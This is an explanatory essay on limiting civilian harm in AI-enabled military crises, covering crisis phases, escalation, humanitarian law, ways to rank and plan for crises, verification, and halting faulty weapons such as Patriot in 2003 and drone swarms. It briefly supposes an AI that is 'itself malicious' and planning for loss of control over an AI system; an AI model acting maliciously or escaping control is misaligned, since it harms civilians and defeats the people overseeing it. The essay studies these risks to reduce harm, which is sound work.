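# Limiting civilian harm once an AI-enabled military crisis has begun

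## What a preparedness regime is and which crises it is meant for

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, propose targets, steer drones, shoot down incoming aircraft and search sensor data for signs of attack. Sometimes these systems fail or governments use them dangerously. Either can bring two states into a confrontation that neither planned and that may kill civilians.

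Governments can try to prevent such a confrontation through treaties, testing standards and limits on what their forces deploy. They can also assume that some confrontations will start anyway, and decide in advance who may switch a system off, how the two governments will contact each other and how hospitals will keep running.

In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution uses "governance regimes" for mechanisms that make AI-powered military crises less likely and "preparedness regimes" for mechanisms that reduce their consequences. She defines an AI-powered military crisis as a confrontation between states that begins when an AI-enabled military system fails or a government uses one in a provocative or dangerous way.

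Sisson's paper grew out of "Track II" talks on AI and national security, in which former officials and outside experts from the United States and China meet without committing their governments. Brookings and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing have run the talks since October 2019. The two teams have met in neutral countries with money from the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. Nearly 40 members took part in the February 2025 round in Munich (CISS, *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue Round XII*, 2025). Three participants, Colin Kahl, Sun Chenghao and Xiao Qian, published replies alongside Sisson's paper. Kahl is a former US under secretary of defense for policy (CISS 2024), and Sun and Xiao are scholars at CISS (China-US Focus). CISS posted Xiao's reply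 (2025) on 18 November 2025, so the exchange dates from that month or a little earlier.

The participants differ on what cooperation needs. Xiao argues that the two countries are in a security dilemma, where each state's efforts to protect itself make the other feel less safe, and that they can escape it only by rebuilding basic trust. Two American participants, Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman, say in the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026) that the dialogue has lasted because both sides have an interest in it, although their governments do not trust each other. Preparedness has better prospects if Hass and Edelman are right, because even rivals who expect the worst of each other gain from knowing whom to call after an accident. Presidents Trump and Xi have since announced that official talks on AI will resume.

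### From failure to retaliation

Sisson divides a crisis into four phases: initiation, action, effect and response. Suppose a patrol drone is an autonomous weapon, meaning that once someone has activated it, it selects and attacks targets without further human action. Glare off the sea distorts the picture from the drone's camera, and its software classifies a ferry as a missile boat (initiation). The drone fires on the ferry (action), passengers die (effect), and the ferry's government bombs the base from which the drone took off (response).

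Sisson lists three kinds of technical failure that can start such a sequence:

- an error in the AI model that engineers can identify, much like an ordinary software fault;
- an error that they cannot identify, because the model is a "black box" or because the AI is itself malicious;
- an unintentional distortion of the signal by the natural world, including space, as with the glare in the ferry case.

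For preparedness, these differ mainly in how soon the responsible state can explain what happened. If its engineers have found the fault, the government can show it to the other side, but if they are baffled, it may be able to offer only an assurance, at a time when assurances count for least. Modern systems make unexplained failures more likely. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) identifies three problems with them: opaque decision processes, behaviour that shifts with new inputs, and performance that degrades after deployment. Sun proposes a standing log of cases in which a system's decisions diverged sharply from what its operators expected, so that investigators can compare new failures with earlier ones.

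Governments can also start a crisis with systems that work properly. Sisson sorts these uses into four kinds, based on whether the government intended them and whether they disrupted or destroyed a function. Disruption means corrupting, distorting, denying or flooding another state's data and signals. Destruction can come through a cyberattack or a physical strike. She counts unauthorised acts as unintended, such as an officer jamming a neighbour's radar without orders.

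Other states cannot see these distinctions. Sisson points out that they observe failures and deliberate uses alike as actions by a military platform. Kahl adds that an outside observer can hardly tell a drone or satellite that runs AI software from one that does not. The injured government therefore knows what hit it, but may have to choose its response without knowing why it was hit or whether AI was involved. It may confine itself to limiting the damage at home, engage the military it holds responsible, or retaliate. If its forces respond with AI-enabled systems, those systems can also fail and start the sequence again.

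Sisson does not say where in this sequence preparedness would act, but her phases make it fairly easy to work out.

| Phase | What happens | What advance arrangements can do |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation | A system fails, or a government uses it dangerously | Little directly, though logs and agreed definitions of an incident must already exist |
| Action | The system strikes, jams or intrudes | Let operators halt it before it acts again |
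| Effect | People die; power, water or defences fail | Shelter and treat civilians, and keep aid moving |
| Response | The injured state decides what to do | Help both governments establish the facts, talk and hold back; later, investigate and compensate |

Sisson defines preparedness regimes in one sentence and spends the rest of her paper on governance, mainly on methods for ranking which causes and responses states should govern first. The boundary between preparedness and governance is loose, since she counts responses to a crisis among the things governance might cover. Kahl is more practical. His "no-regrets" measures include standard communication procedures for unintended effects, and voice and text checks to keep fabricated messages out of crisis channels. Sun wants those channels to carry technical evidence that distinguishes a malfunction from an attack. In their replies, neither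 explains how these arrangements would work. The content of preparedness therefore has to come from other fields, whose experience mostly predates military AI: weapons engineering, accident investigation, Cold War diplomacy, humanitarian work and the armed forces' own procedures for dealing with civilian harm.

Progress on prevention would make preparedness less pressing, but there has been little. States have debated lethal autonomous weapons under a UN convention since 2014 without agreeing on what counts as one, according to *Racing Ahead, Falling Apart* (2026), from the Japan Institute of International Affairs. The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI and nuclear risk in 2025, but it is nonbinding. *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a report by a study group at Harvard's Belfer Center, finds no global agreement on military AI, only overlapping sets of voluntary principles.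 Kahl's point that AI-enabled platforms are hard to tell from others helps explain why. A treaty partner could confirm compliance only through inspections so intrusive that each side would suspect espionage. Many preparedness measures avoid this problem because a state can install a shutdown procedure or train its hospitals without checking what its rival has.

### What armed forces use AI for now

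The best-known military use is the decision-support system, software that analyses data and proposes targets or courses of action to a human who decides. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) distinguishes systems that describe a situation, predict what may happen next or recommend what to do. The American example is the Maven Smart System, which runs on Palantir software. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Maven helped US and Israeli forces strike more than 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours, and 13,000 within a month. Maven is no longer only for specialists. More than 100,000 personnel use it, according to a Pentagon official cited by Harper (2026).

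Air defence leaves less time for a human decision, and automation has gone further there. *Перехватчики нового поколения* ("New-generation interceptors", 2026), from the Ukrainian news agency УНН, reports that a Ukrainian developer has automated 95 per cent of the process of downing a drone with an interceptor drone, and has tested the system in combat in the Kharkiv region. NV's *How Ukrainian AI-guided robotic turrets down Russian jet drones with shrapnel clouds* (2026) describes more than a dozen AI-guided gun turrets around Kyiv that shoot down jet-powered drones.

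Attack drones use AI to navigate and to find targets when jamming cuts the link to their operators. Ukraine has sent AI-enabled drones against Russian bomber bases and early-warning radars, which SIPRI treats as a nuclear matter because Russia's deterrent depends on both. After one such attack, Operation Spider Web, some Russian experts raised the possibility of a nuclear response and some military bloggers called for one, though SIPRI (2026) found no similar calls among officials. In a swarm, many drones share data and adjust to one another, and their numbers can overwhelm a defence. The Belfer Center report cites American programmes in which a single operator would coordinate several autonomous aircraft.

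AI can strengthen both the defence of networks and cyberattacks on them. In a hypothetical case from SIPRI, one state uses AI to mount a sophisticated cyberattack on a space system that happens to serve both conventional and nuclear forces, and the victim responds as though its nuclear deterrent were under attack.

Warning systems search satellite and radar data for signs of an attack. According to SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), AI can improve such warning but also raise the risk of unintended nuclear escalation. Secrecy makes it hard to say how far any nuclear-armed state has adopted AI for warning. The standard example of what can go wrong predates modern AI. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false and did not pass it on.

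### How a crisis grows

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict. SIPRI describes the three kinds that researchers usually distinguish, and each has a historical example.

- **Deliberate escalation:** a state means to escalate. Germany did so in 1917 when it resumed unrestricted submarine warfare in the hope of starving Britain out.
- **Inadvertent escalation:** a state means to act but does not foresee that the act will escalate the conflict, usually because it crosses a line that matters to the other side. UN forces advanced into North Korea in 1950, and China entered the war.
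- **Accidental escalation:** the act itself was a mistake, or nobody in authority had ordered it. German bombers hit London by mistake in August 1940, and British aircraft raided Berlin the next night.

Sisson's categories fit this scheme reasonably well. Technical failures and unauthorised uses can cause accidental escalation, a use that a government does not realise is provocative can cause inadvertent escalation, and a knowing provocation is deliberate escalation. Each type calls for different measures. For example, proof that a drone malfunctioned may calm a government that is about to respond to an accident, but it will not stop a government that wants a wider war.

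The distinction also bears on an objection to preparedness regimes. MIT Center for International Studies' *Wars Are Not Accidents* argues that few wars have broken out without policymakers' authorisation. If so, a malfunctioning drone is unlikely to start a war by itself. But the article accepts that incidents can escalate a crisis. In the raids of 1940, an accident came first, and a government then chose how to respond. The argument therefore weakens the case for preparing against runaway machines but strengthens the case for arrangements that reach leaders before they choose, because on this account their choice turns an incident into a war.

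### The law that protects civilians

International humanitarian law governs conduct in armed conflict, and three of its duties set the minimum protection that civilians are owed.

The principle of distinction requires forces to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Software could undermine it. In an example from *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a study from the UN's disarmament research institute (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, 2025), a surveillance drone's algorithm mistakes a civilian man for a combatant because its training data imply that most combatants are men.

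Proportionality forbids an attack, even on a lawful target, if the attacker expects civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. A single army truck parked beside a crowded market is a military objective, but destroying it with a large bomb would probably be unlawful.

Precautions are the steps an attacker must take, where feasible, to spare civilians. These include verifying the target, choosing the weapon and timing carefully, and calling off the attack if the facts turn out to differ from what the attacker believed. A simple example is striking an arms factory at night, after the workers have gone home.

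AI could make these duties easier to meet as well as harder. Persi Paoli and colleagues suggest that software might combine blast radius, population density and timing to advise a commander on proportionality, or propose tactics that put fewer civilians at risk. The law also permits a good deal of suffering, since it does not prohibit every civilian death and an honest mistake is not always a violation. A preparedness regime can therefore reasonably aim for less harm than the law allows.

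### Incidents in peacetime and errors in war

Preparedness needs a division similar to the one Persi Paoli and colleagues draw between armed conflict and other military operations. They separate the two because each raises different legal and operational questions, but they warn that the same type of operation can fall into either category depending on its intensity.

Sisson's model best fits a sudden incident between states at peace, such as an armed drone firing on a foreign aircraft during an interception or on a ship it was shadowing. Kahl has routine interceptions and shadowing in mind when he proposes that both sides require a person's approval before any use of a weapon. The gravest danger to civilians is the war that might follow such an incident. Embassies are still open, the two armies are not yet fighting, and leaders can wait for an explanation if someone can get one to them.

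A grave error within a war already under way is a different case. One example is the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) linked to the wider debate over AI targeting. Such an error doesn't fit Sisson's definition well because the confrontation began before it, though the later phases look much the same. The injured side has every reason to assume the strike was deliberate, and diplomats may have left. Restraint still matters, because an atrocity can draw in other states or end whatever limits the two sides had been observing. But the most immediate danger is that the same bad data or faulty model will produce another strike. If confirming a suspected error took an hour, forces operating at the pace of the first day in Iran would hit about 40 more targets in that time.

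## Deciding which crises to prepare for

A government that wants to prepare for both peacetime incidents and wartime errors must still choose among the many ways either could begin. Procedures for a drone that fires on a ferry are little help with a false warning of nuclear attack, and few ministries have the staff to plan for both in detail. Sisson offers three methods for ranking AI-powered military crises. She meant them to help the United States and China agree on what to govern first, but a planner deciding what to prepare for needs much the same information and faces the same gaps in it.

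### Three ways to rank crises

The most common way to decide which crises to prepare for is to multiply the probability of each crisis by the seriousness of its effects. But Sisson points out that analysts have no widely accepted way to estimate the probability, even for a broad category of AI-powered military crisis. Sun calls it incalculable because there is too little data on real failures of military AI. Governments that insist on an estimate may also leave out risks they cannot estimate. According to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026), Britain's National Security Risk Assessment excludes emerging risks more than two years away and any risk that assessors consider less likely than once in 100,000 years.

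Sisson's second method is to count scenarios. For each category of system, such as surveillance, command and control, or cyber tools, analysts list the foreseeable ways its failure or its use by a government could start a crisis, and the category with the longest list gets the most weight. This avoids estimating probabilities, but nobody can foresee every scenario, and the count depends on who draws up the list. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency once based its planning on 15 national scenarios, 12 of which concerned terrorism, and Mengesha and colleagues note that the resulting list of capabilities was also weighted toward terrorism. An analyst can also raise a category's score by splitting one scenario into three.

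The third method ranks systems by maturity, meaning how soon they will be ready for military use. Sun considers it the most practical of the three because it directs attention to what armed forces are about to field. Geist and Lohn (2018), quoted in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), offer some support for this view. They argue that the riskiest time comes just after AI enables a new capability, during a "break-in period" when errors and misunderstandings are relatively likely. But the method relies on forecasts of product development, which planners must keep revising, and a technology that looked immature may enter service suddenly. Maturity also doesn't indicate how much harm a system could cause. For example, software that schedules truck repairs may be ready years before software that searches radar data for missiles.

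Planners can combine any of these methods with a judgement of how severely a crisis would affect civilians. Sisson sees no grounds for trusting one method over the others, but she does not accept this uncertainty as a reason to wait. Sun proposes a hybrid in which governments prioritise mature applications and monitor emerging ones. A defence ministry might write procedures now for the drones and decision-support systems it already operates, and review every six months which new systems are close enough to deployment to need their own. This seems sensible if the monitoring gives enough notice, but six months' warning would be of little use to a hospital network that needs two years to install backup power.

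### What a wrong probability does to the ranking

The first method depends heavily on its weakest input, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose scenario A is a false warning that leads to missile strikes on cities, and scenario B is an autonomous weapon that fires on a passenger ship.

| | Chance per year | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario A | 2% | 5,000 | 100 |
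| Scenario B | 20% | 100 | 20 |
| Scenario A, if its true chance is ten times lower | 0.2% | 5,000 | 10 |

On the first estimate, scenario A has a 2 per cent chance of occurring each year (about once in 50 years) and deserves five times as much attention as scenario B. The two rank equally if A's yearly chance is 0.4 per cent (once in 250 years), and B comes first if A's chance is lower than that. Ten years without scenario A would give a planner very little evidence about whether its yearly chance is 2 per cent or 0.2 per cent, because the probability of such a decade is 82 per cent in the first case and 98 per cent in the second.

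Suppose that some measure, such as better emergency care, halves the deaths in both scenarios. Expected deaths fall from 120 to 60 a year on the first estimate and from 30 to 15 on the second. In general, if *p* is the probability of each scenario and *s* the number of deaths it causes, the expected loss is the sum of *p* × *s* over all scenarios. Halving every *s* halves the sum, whatever the values of *p*. A government can therefore be confident that a measure that halves deaths in every scenario will halve its expected losses, even if it has no idea which crisis is coming.

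This is a reason to prepare measures that help in many kinds of crisis. The probabilities still matter, though. The measure saves 60 lives a year on one estimate and 15 on the other, and that difference could determine whether the money would be better spent on vaccines. The probabilities also matter because few measures work equally well in every crisis. One that halves deaths on the passenger ship but does nothing for the cities reduces the expected loss by a twelfth on the first estimate and by a third on the second.

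Planners also have to guess how effective most preparations would be. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes current efforts to build resilience to AI risks as "uneven and largely untested", referring to civilian measures such as protocols for responding to cyberattacks. There is even less evidence on measures for military crises.

### Planning by capability

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that incident response is particularly necessary where prevention is difficult, and that its main challenge is that unknown incidents are hard to prepare for. One way to address this is capability-based planning, which defence planners have long used. Planners ask what a government would need to be able to do in a wide range of crises, rather than which crisis is most likely, and then build the abilities that many of those crises would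 require.

Mengesha and colleagues apply the method to AI, beginning with a warning from public health. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, so planners had identified roughly the right kind of disaster. But their preparations did not anticipate a virus that people spread without symptoms, and they served the country badly against COVID-19.

The method has four steps.

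1. **Build a varied set of scenarios.** The researchers take four classes of crisis: loss of control over an AI system, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attack and AI-assisted cyberattack. Within each class they vary three yes-or-no features, which yields eight combinations, and they look for a scenario to fit each. For cyberattacks the features are whether anyone intends the outcome, whether access to the AI is concentrated or diffuse, and whether a human approves the decisive action. Other classes use different features, such as whether the actor has authority to use the system or whether the harm is tangible.
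2. **List the capabilities.** Each pairs a function with a target, for example "contain" with "deployed systems".
3. **Rate each capability in each scenario.** Raters first answer three yes-or-no questions: does the scenario create a need for the capability, could a competent government improvise it in time, and would the response fail without it? They then score its effectiveness and its harmful side effects on three-point scales.
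4. **Apply a decision rule.** A "no-regret" rule counts the scenarios in which a capability helps at least partly without severe side effects. Other rules count only decisive capabilities, or only those that have no substitute in the worst cases.

In a pilot, the team rated 13 of 65 capabilities. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule, so a government could start on both before deciding how much risk to accept. The exception was the rule that counted only capabilities that change the course of a crisis. Coordination was useful in nearly every scenario but seldom met this test. Mobilising institutions met it in 4 per cent of scenarios, compared with 32 per cent for containing deployed systems.

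The pilot also suggests that governments could improvise few of these capabilities. It also suggests that 12 of the 13 were indispensable in some loss-of-control scenarios, so a single gap might cause the whole response to fail. The researchers recommend naming a lead institution for each class of crisis in advance and checking which companies, regulators and allies it would have to work with.

These results are weak evidence because the researchers assigned the ratings themselves, with at most two per capability. They describe the specific ranking as tentative. Every scenario gets equal weight, so the results still depend on a judgement about which scenarios to include. The method also leaves out when to act and whether a particular government already has what it needs.

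None of the four classes centres on two armed states reacting to each other, so the procedure should transfer to military crises more easily than the ratings. Two of the procedure's three features, intent and human approval, already match distinctions in Sisson's model, and a planner could replace the third with whether the states are at peace or at war. The grid below gives illustrative judgements for four of the eight combinations.

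| Scenario | Halting the system | Reaching the other government | Sheltering and treating civilians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peace; malfunction; no human approval: a patrol drone fires on a ferry | Prevents a second attack | May prevent retaliation | Helps |
| Peace; deliberate; human approval: a government jams a neighbour's air-traffic radar | No help, since the system is obeying orders | May end the jamming | Helps if aircraft crash |
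| War; malfunction; human approval: an officer approves a strike on a clinic that software has labelled a barracks | Prevents further strikes based on the same error | Difficult, perhaps through a third country | Helps |
| War; deliberate; no human approval: a state releases a swarm over a city | Only if the attacker wants to | Little help | Helps |

Care for civilians is useful in every row, so it is a strong candidate under a no-regret rule. But it cannot prevent the retaliation that turns the sinking of a ferry into a war, so a planner who values decisive capabilities would put more money into the first two columns. A military version would also need ratings of how the adversary might react. For example, switching off a faulty air-defence system protects airliners but exposes the city beneath it to attack while the system is off.

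### How much the two sides must be able to check

Some helpful measures need a rival's cooperation, and rivals may refuse to rely on promises they cannot check.

AI-enabled weapons are hard to tell from others, which is half of what Kahl calls a "double-distinguishability" problem. The other half is that AI software with military uses, such as a tool for breaking into networks, may be on both civilian and military computers, so inspectors could not inspect only military sites.

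AI systems are harder to inspect than nuclear missiles were, because inspectors could identify missiles with instruments, and no comparable instrument can show how an AI system will behave. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives the example of two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, which looked identical from outside, although a 1987 treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads.

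States may fail to agree on verification even when they have good instruments. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. They settled for a treaty that did not cover underground tests. Daley expects AI to make such disputes harder, because fear of espionage leads a state to restrict access, the restrictions leave doubt about compliance, and opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand still more access. His example is an agreement to declare large AI training runs in advance and let monitors check them. Software inside a weapon would be harder to verify, because it leaves no trace as visible to outsiders as the large data centres those runs require.

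A state can avoid these disputes by choosing preparedness measures it can take alone. The Washington think tank CNAS (2021) points out that even confidence-building measures can be unilateral. Kahl's proposed protocols for confirming that a voice or text message is genuine would need a partner, but both sides would test them on every call.

Measures are harder to rely on when they require a government to believe what the other side tells it. A government can say over a hotline that a strike was a malfunction, but it may be unwilling to share the data that would prove this, because the data might reveal how the weapon selects targets. Kahl's pledge of human authorisation during routine encounters is even harder to check, since nobody outside the ship or command post can see whether an officer approved the shot. Sun adds that such approval is often a formality even where the rules require it.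 The pledge is therefore little easier to verify than an arms control treaty.

Modest agreements to share information have an encouraging record. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to notify each other before launching ballistic missiles, and Pacific Forum's *Mitigating Miscalculation* (2026) reports that the United States and Russia still do so. By contrast, New START, which capped their nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. Daley makes a similar case for declaring training runs, which he considers a weaker agreement than a limit on capabilities but one that reduces surprise while letting both sides keep developing AI. The missile example is a somewhat optimistic guide to AI, because satellites can detect a launch and so reveal a missing notification, whereas a state could conceal many AI malfunctions.

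### Whether preparation encourages recklessness

Critics can object that a government will field riskier systems if it expects someone to contain the damage. This objection combines moral hazard and risk compensation. Moral hazard arises when one party takes a risk and another bears the loss, as when a state deploys an unreliable weapon and aid organisations treat the wounded. In risk compensation, people take more chances because an activity has become safer, as when a minister approves a drone swarm because it has a reliable off-switch.

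The best theoretical support for the idea that preparedness can weaken restraint comes from Stafford and colleagues, who model two states racing to use a risky technology. Each can wait until it understands the technology better or deploy early in the hope of winning. They find that when states are holding back from the most dangerous versions, making those versions safer can tempt states to deploy them, which offsets some of the safety gain or even increases the total risk. By the same reasoning, a disaster that does less damage would presumably deter states less. But this effect depends on caution holding states back, so there is less restraint for preparedness to undo where armed forces have already fielded a system.

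*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players' unsafe choices depended on how the race was going rather than on how high the risk was. If governments behave similarly, better emergency plans will hardly change what they deploy, because fear of losing drives the decision. But players in an idealised game are not responsible for real deaths, so the experiment is only weak evidence that better plans won't encourage riskier deployment.

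Drones provide evidence from military practice because they let a country use force without risking the lives of its own crews. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) reviews earlier studies that found American presidents, officials and members of the public more willing to deploy drones than crewed aircraft, which is consistent with the objection. To study what happens after deployment, Lin-Greenberg ran seven wargames in which 28 participants with military experience planned a response after a fictional country shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft. All three teams that lost a crewed aircraft and the four people aboard recommended retaliatory strikes, while none of the four teams that lost a drone did.

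The games were few and involved planning staff rather than elected leaders, but real events have followed a similar course. Russia publicly ignored Turkey's destruction of a Russian drone in October 2015, but bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria after Turkey shot down a Russian jet the next month. *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* (Dizikes, 2025) reports that Lin-Greenberg uses the term "moral hazard" for leaders' greater readiness to send drones. Boston University's *The Remote Revolution* summarises the overall effect he describes as more frequent but generally less intense conflicts.

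If preparedness halves the deaths in each crisis, it does more harm than good only if it also makes crises more than twice as frequent. No study has measured its effect on how often crises occur, but hospital generators or a hotline seem unlikely to double the number, since neither makes a weapon more useful to the state that owns it. The objection that preparedness encourages crises is stronger against off-switches and other safeguards that commanders could cite as a reason to deploy a system. A government can limit that danger by deciding which systems are reliable enough to field before it considers whether it could stop them.

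## Stopping a weapon or system that is misbehaving

When an AI-enabled weapon has attacked the wrong target, the most urgent task is to keep it from attacking another. Someone has to notice the fault, decide to halt the system, get the order to it and confirm that the order worked. Commanders then have to make safe any other weapons that might have the same fault.

### From noticing the fault to making the force safe

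A crew that mistakenly shoots down an airliner can believe the shot was a success, because in the control cabin they see only a hostile symbol disappear from the screen. They will probably learn of the mistake from someone outside, perhaps an air traffic controller who has lost contact with the plane. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* warns that failures are harder to detect when people trust AI outputs too much, and gives the example of a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in the desert. An independent check could help, such as an alarm that sounds when a weapon fires at something on a civilian flight path.

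Whoever decides to halt has several options, though some exist only if engineers built them in beforehand.

| Option | What it stops | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off one unit | Further shots by that unit | Others with the same fault keep firing |
| Hold fire across a force | Shots by every unit that receives the order | Leaves a gap in the defence |
| Revert to manual operation | Shots that no person has approved | Operators may be looking at the same wrong data |
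| Let weapons expire after a set time or outside a set area | Weapons that no order can reach | Does nothing until the weapon reaches the limit |
| Program a safe response to a lost radio link | Weapons cut off from their operators | An enemy can trigger it by jamming |

If a system has a broken sensor, switching off that system is enough, but a software fault may cause the same error in every system running that version. In *AI on the Frontline*, Kreps (2025) proposes that every AI-assisted recommendation carry a timestamp, the model version and the confidence threshold in use. She wants this mainly for later reviews, but a commander could also use the version number to identify which systems to stop. Kreps also describes military units adopting commercial AI tools without formal approval. A commander would struggle to withdraw these tools if nobody had reported using them.

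Switching off a decision-support system prevents new recommendations, but officers may already have approved earlier ones, and aircraft may be on their way. Headquarters therefore needs a way to find and call back every pending strike that relied on the suspect model or data.

After ordering a halt, the crew needs a signal showing that the launcher is disarmed, because a launcher that has stopped firing may only have run out of targets. If no signal comes, they need a way to cut its power. They can then unload weapons, recall drones and preserve the logs that investigators will need. It makes sense for stopping to be easier than restarting. For example, a junior operator might be allowed to halt a battery that only a senior officer could return to service.

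### Where the time goes

Suppose an air-defence battery fires at the wrong aircraft and can fire again every 15 seconds. If a halt takes 90 seconds to take effect, the battery can fire up to six more times. In general, the maximum number of further shots is the delay divided by the interval between shots, rounded down. The table splits the 90 seconds into invented times for each step in halting the battery and shows what happens if the armed forces improve only that step.

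| Step | Time now | Improvement | New time | Total delay | Further shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the fault | 40 s | Automatic alarm | 15 s | 65 s | 4 |
| Decide to halt | 25 s | Let the crew halt without asking | 5 s | 70 s | 4 |
| Transmit the order | 10 s | Faster data link | 5 s | 85 s | 5 |
| Take effect and confirm | 15 s | Faster launcher controls | 10 s | 85 s | 5 |

The decision is the easiest step to shorten, since doing so takes only a standing order and some training. The alarm prevents just as many shots, but it requires new software and data, and it will sometimes go off when nothing is wrong. Together, the two improvements reduce the delay to 45 seconds and the number of further shots to three.

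A commander could also make the weapon fire more slowly. If the battery had to wait 45 seconds between shots, it could fire only two more within the original 90 seconds, but it would then be of little use against a volley of missiles. Without that delay, ten batteries with the same fault could fire up to 60 further shots in 90 seconds if each had a target in view. An order that reached only one of them would leave the other nine able to fire.

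### The Patriot errors of 2003

The best-documented failures of this kind involve Patriot, an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot followed rules written by engineers and did not use modern machine learning. But its crews supervised an automated system under time pressure, as operators of AI-enabled air defences do now.

On 23 March a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew sent an electronic query to check whether it was friendly, received no reply and had about a minute to decide. A British board of inquiry concluded that the criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad and that the jet's identification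 equipment had probably failed. The battery's full communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew knew little about other traffic in the area.

The next day, an American F-16 pilot received a warning that a radar had locked on to him, and he fired a missile at the radar, which belonged to a Patriot battery. Nobody was hurt.

On 2 April Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot, in his F/A-18 over central Iraq. This time the system had reported a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that an officer ordered the launchers to be ready as a precaution. Because the system was in automatic mode, it fired once they were ready, although nobody had ordered it to.

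A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot air defense system operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained crews to trust its software. That approach suited a heavy missile attack, but in the 2003 Iraq war Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With so many friendly flights and some 60 Patriot units deployed, even a very rare error was likely to happen. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied Patriot's shootdowns of friendly aircraft, blamed both uncritical trust in automation and training that relied on routine drills.

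The task force called for more operator control over major actions, better identification of friendly aircraft and better links between Patriot and other air defences. Hawley's team recommended redesigning the operators' role and training them to greater expertise. The Army made changes, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that the technical repairs had gone further than the improvements in training.

In these cases, an order to hold fire against aircraft might not have saved any of the three men, because the software had classified both jets as missiles. A reliable halt should therefore not depend on a classification that may be wrong. One alternative is to disarm launchers whenever friendly aircraft are due to pass through a corridor.

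Manual operation is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds. The crew that shot down the Tornado made the decision themselves, based on a false label. Kreps cites the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 civilians. Investigators concluded that the ship's Aegis combat system had worked as designed and that its operators had misread ambiguous signals under stress. Kreps attributes this partly to poor preparation for degraded conditions. Crews can prepare by running drills with jammed radios and false tracks.

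A faster off-switch at the battery would not have helped White either. He was killed ten days after the first fatal shootdown, and he might have survived if the whole force had adopted a rule after that incident that no Patriot could launch without a fresh human decision.

### When no order can get through

Attack drones already use AI to keep going when jamming cuts their radio link. A former Pentagon official whose office rewrote the US policy on autonomous weapons argues in War on the Rocks that the war in Ukraine has shown that such weapons are necessary. But jamming that cuts the radio link can also block an order to halt.

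Designers therefore have to decide in advance what a weapon does when it loses contact. It can return to base, or circle for a few minutes in case the link recovers. It can attack only targets that a person selected before the link failed, or it can keep looking for targets on its own. The last option is the most useful to a commander under heavy jamming, but it also puts civilians in the most danger if the software is faulty.

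Expiry limits, which disable a weapon after a set time, work without a radio link. The Hague Convention of 1907 required unanchored contact mines to become harmless within an hour of leaving the control of whoever laid them. A 1996 protocol on landmines set reliability standards for remotely delivered anti-personnel mines: at least 90 per cent must self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand may still work after 120 days. No comparable international standard exists for drones. A time limit is also harder to defeat than an area limit, because an enemy can send false satellite-navigation signals to make a drone misjudge its position, but the drone carries its own clock.

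A swarm is harder to halt than a single weapon. If a halt order reaches 95 per cent of a swarm of 200 drones, ten remain active. The software may also treat the halted drones as casualties and reassign their targets to those ten. The order therefore has to cancel the whole swarm's mission as well as switch off individual drones. One design would have each drone stop attacking unless it receives a renewed authorisation every 60 seconds. Any drone that lost contact would then stop attacking within a minute, but the enemy could also stop a properly working swarm by jamming its communications.

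Testing could show how often such designs work, but little of it is public. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes that the Pentagon has said little about how it applies its rules to specific weapons. So outsiders cannot tell how an American swarm would respond to a halt order, let alone a Chinese or Russian one.

If a drone cannot be stopped, its operators can still warn others. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) recommends creating mechanisms to indicate that an uncrewed system is out of control. Such a signal could let a foreign ship keep clear, or shoot the drone down without assuming that an attack has begun. The ship's captain would have to trust the signal, though, because outsiders cannot readily check how a drone is being controlled.

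### The danger of stopping

The main objection to making weapons easy to halt is that a halt leaves forces, and the cities they protect, undefended. CNAS argues that in modern naval warfare the side that first attacks effectively is likely to win, so even a ten-minute halt could decide a battle. An enemy might also cause the halt by jamming the link or staging events that look like malfunctions. CNAS notes that adversaries may provoke an uncrewed system to study its reaction. A rival who learned what makes a crew stop firing could use this to cause a halt at the start of an attack.

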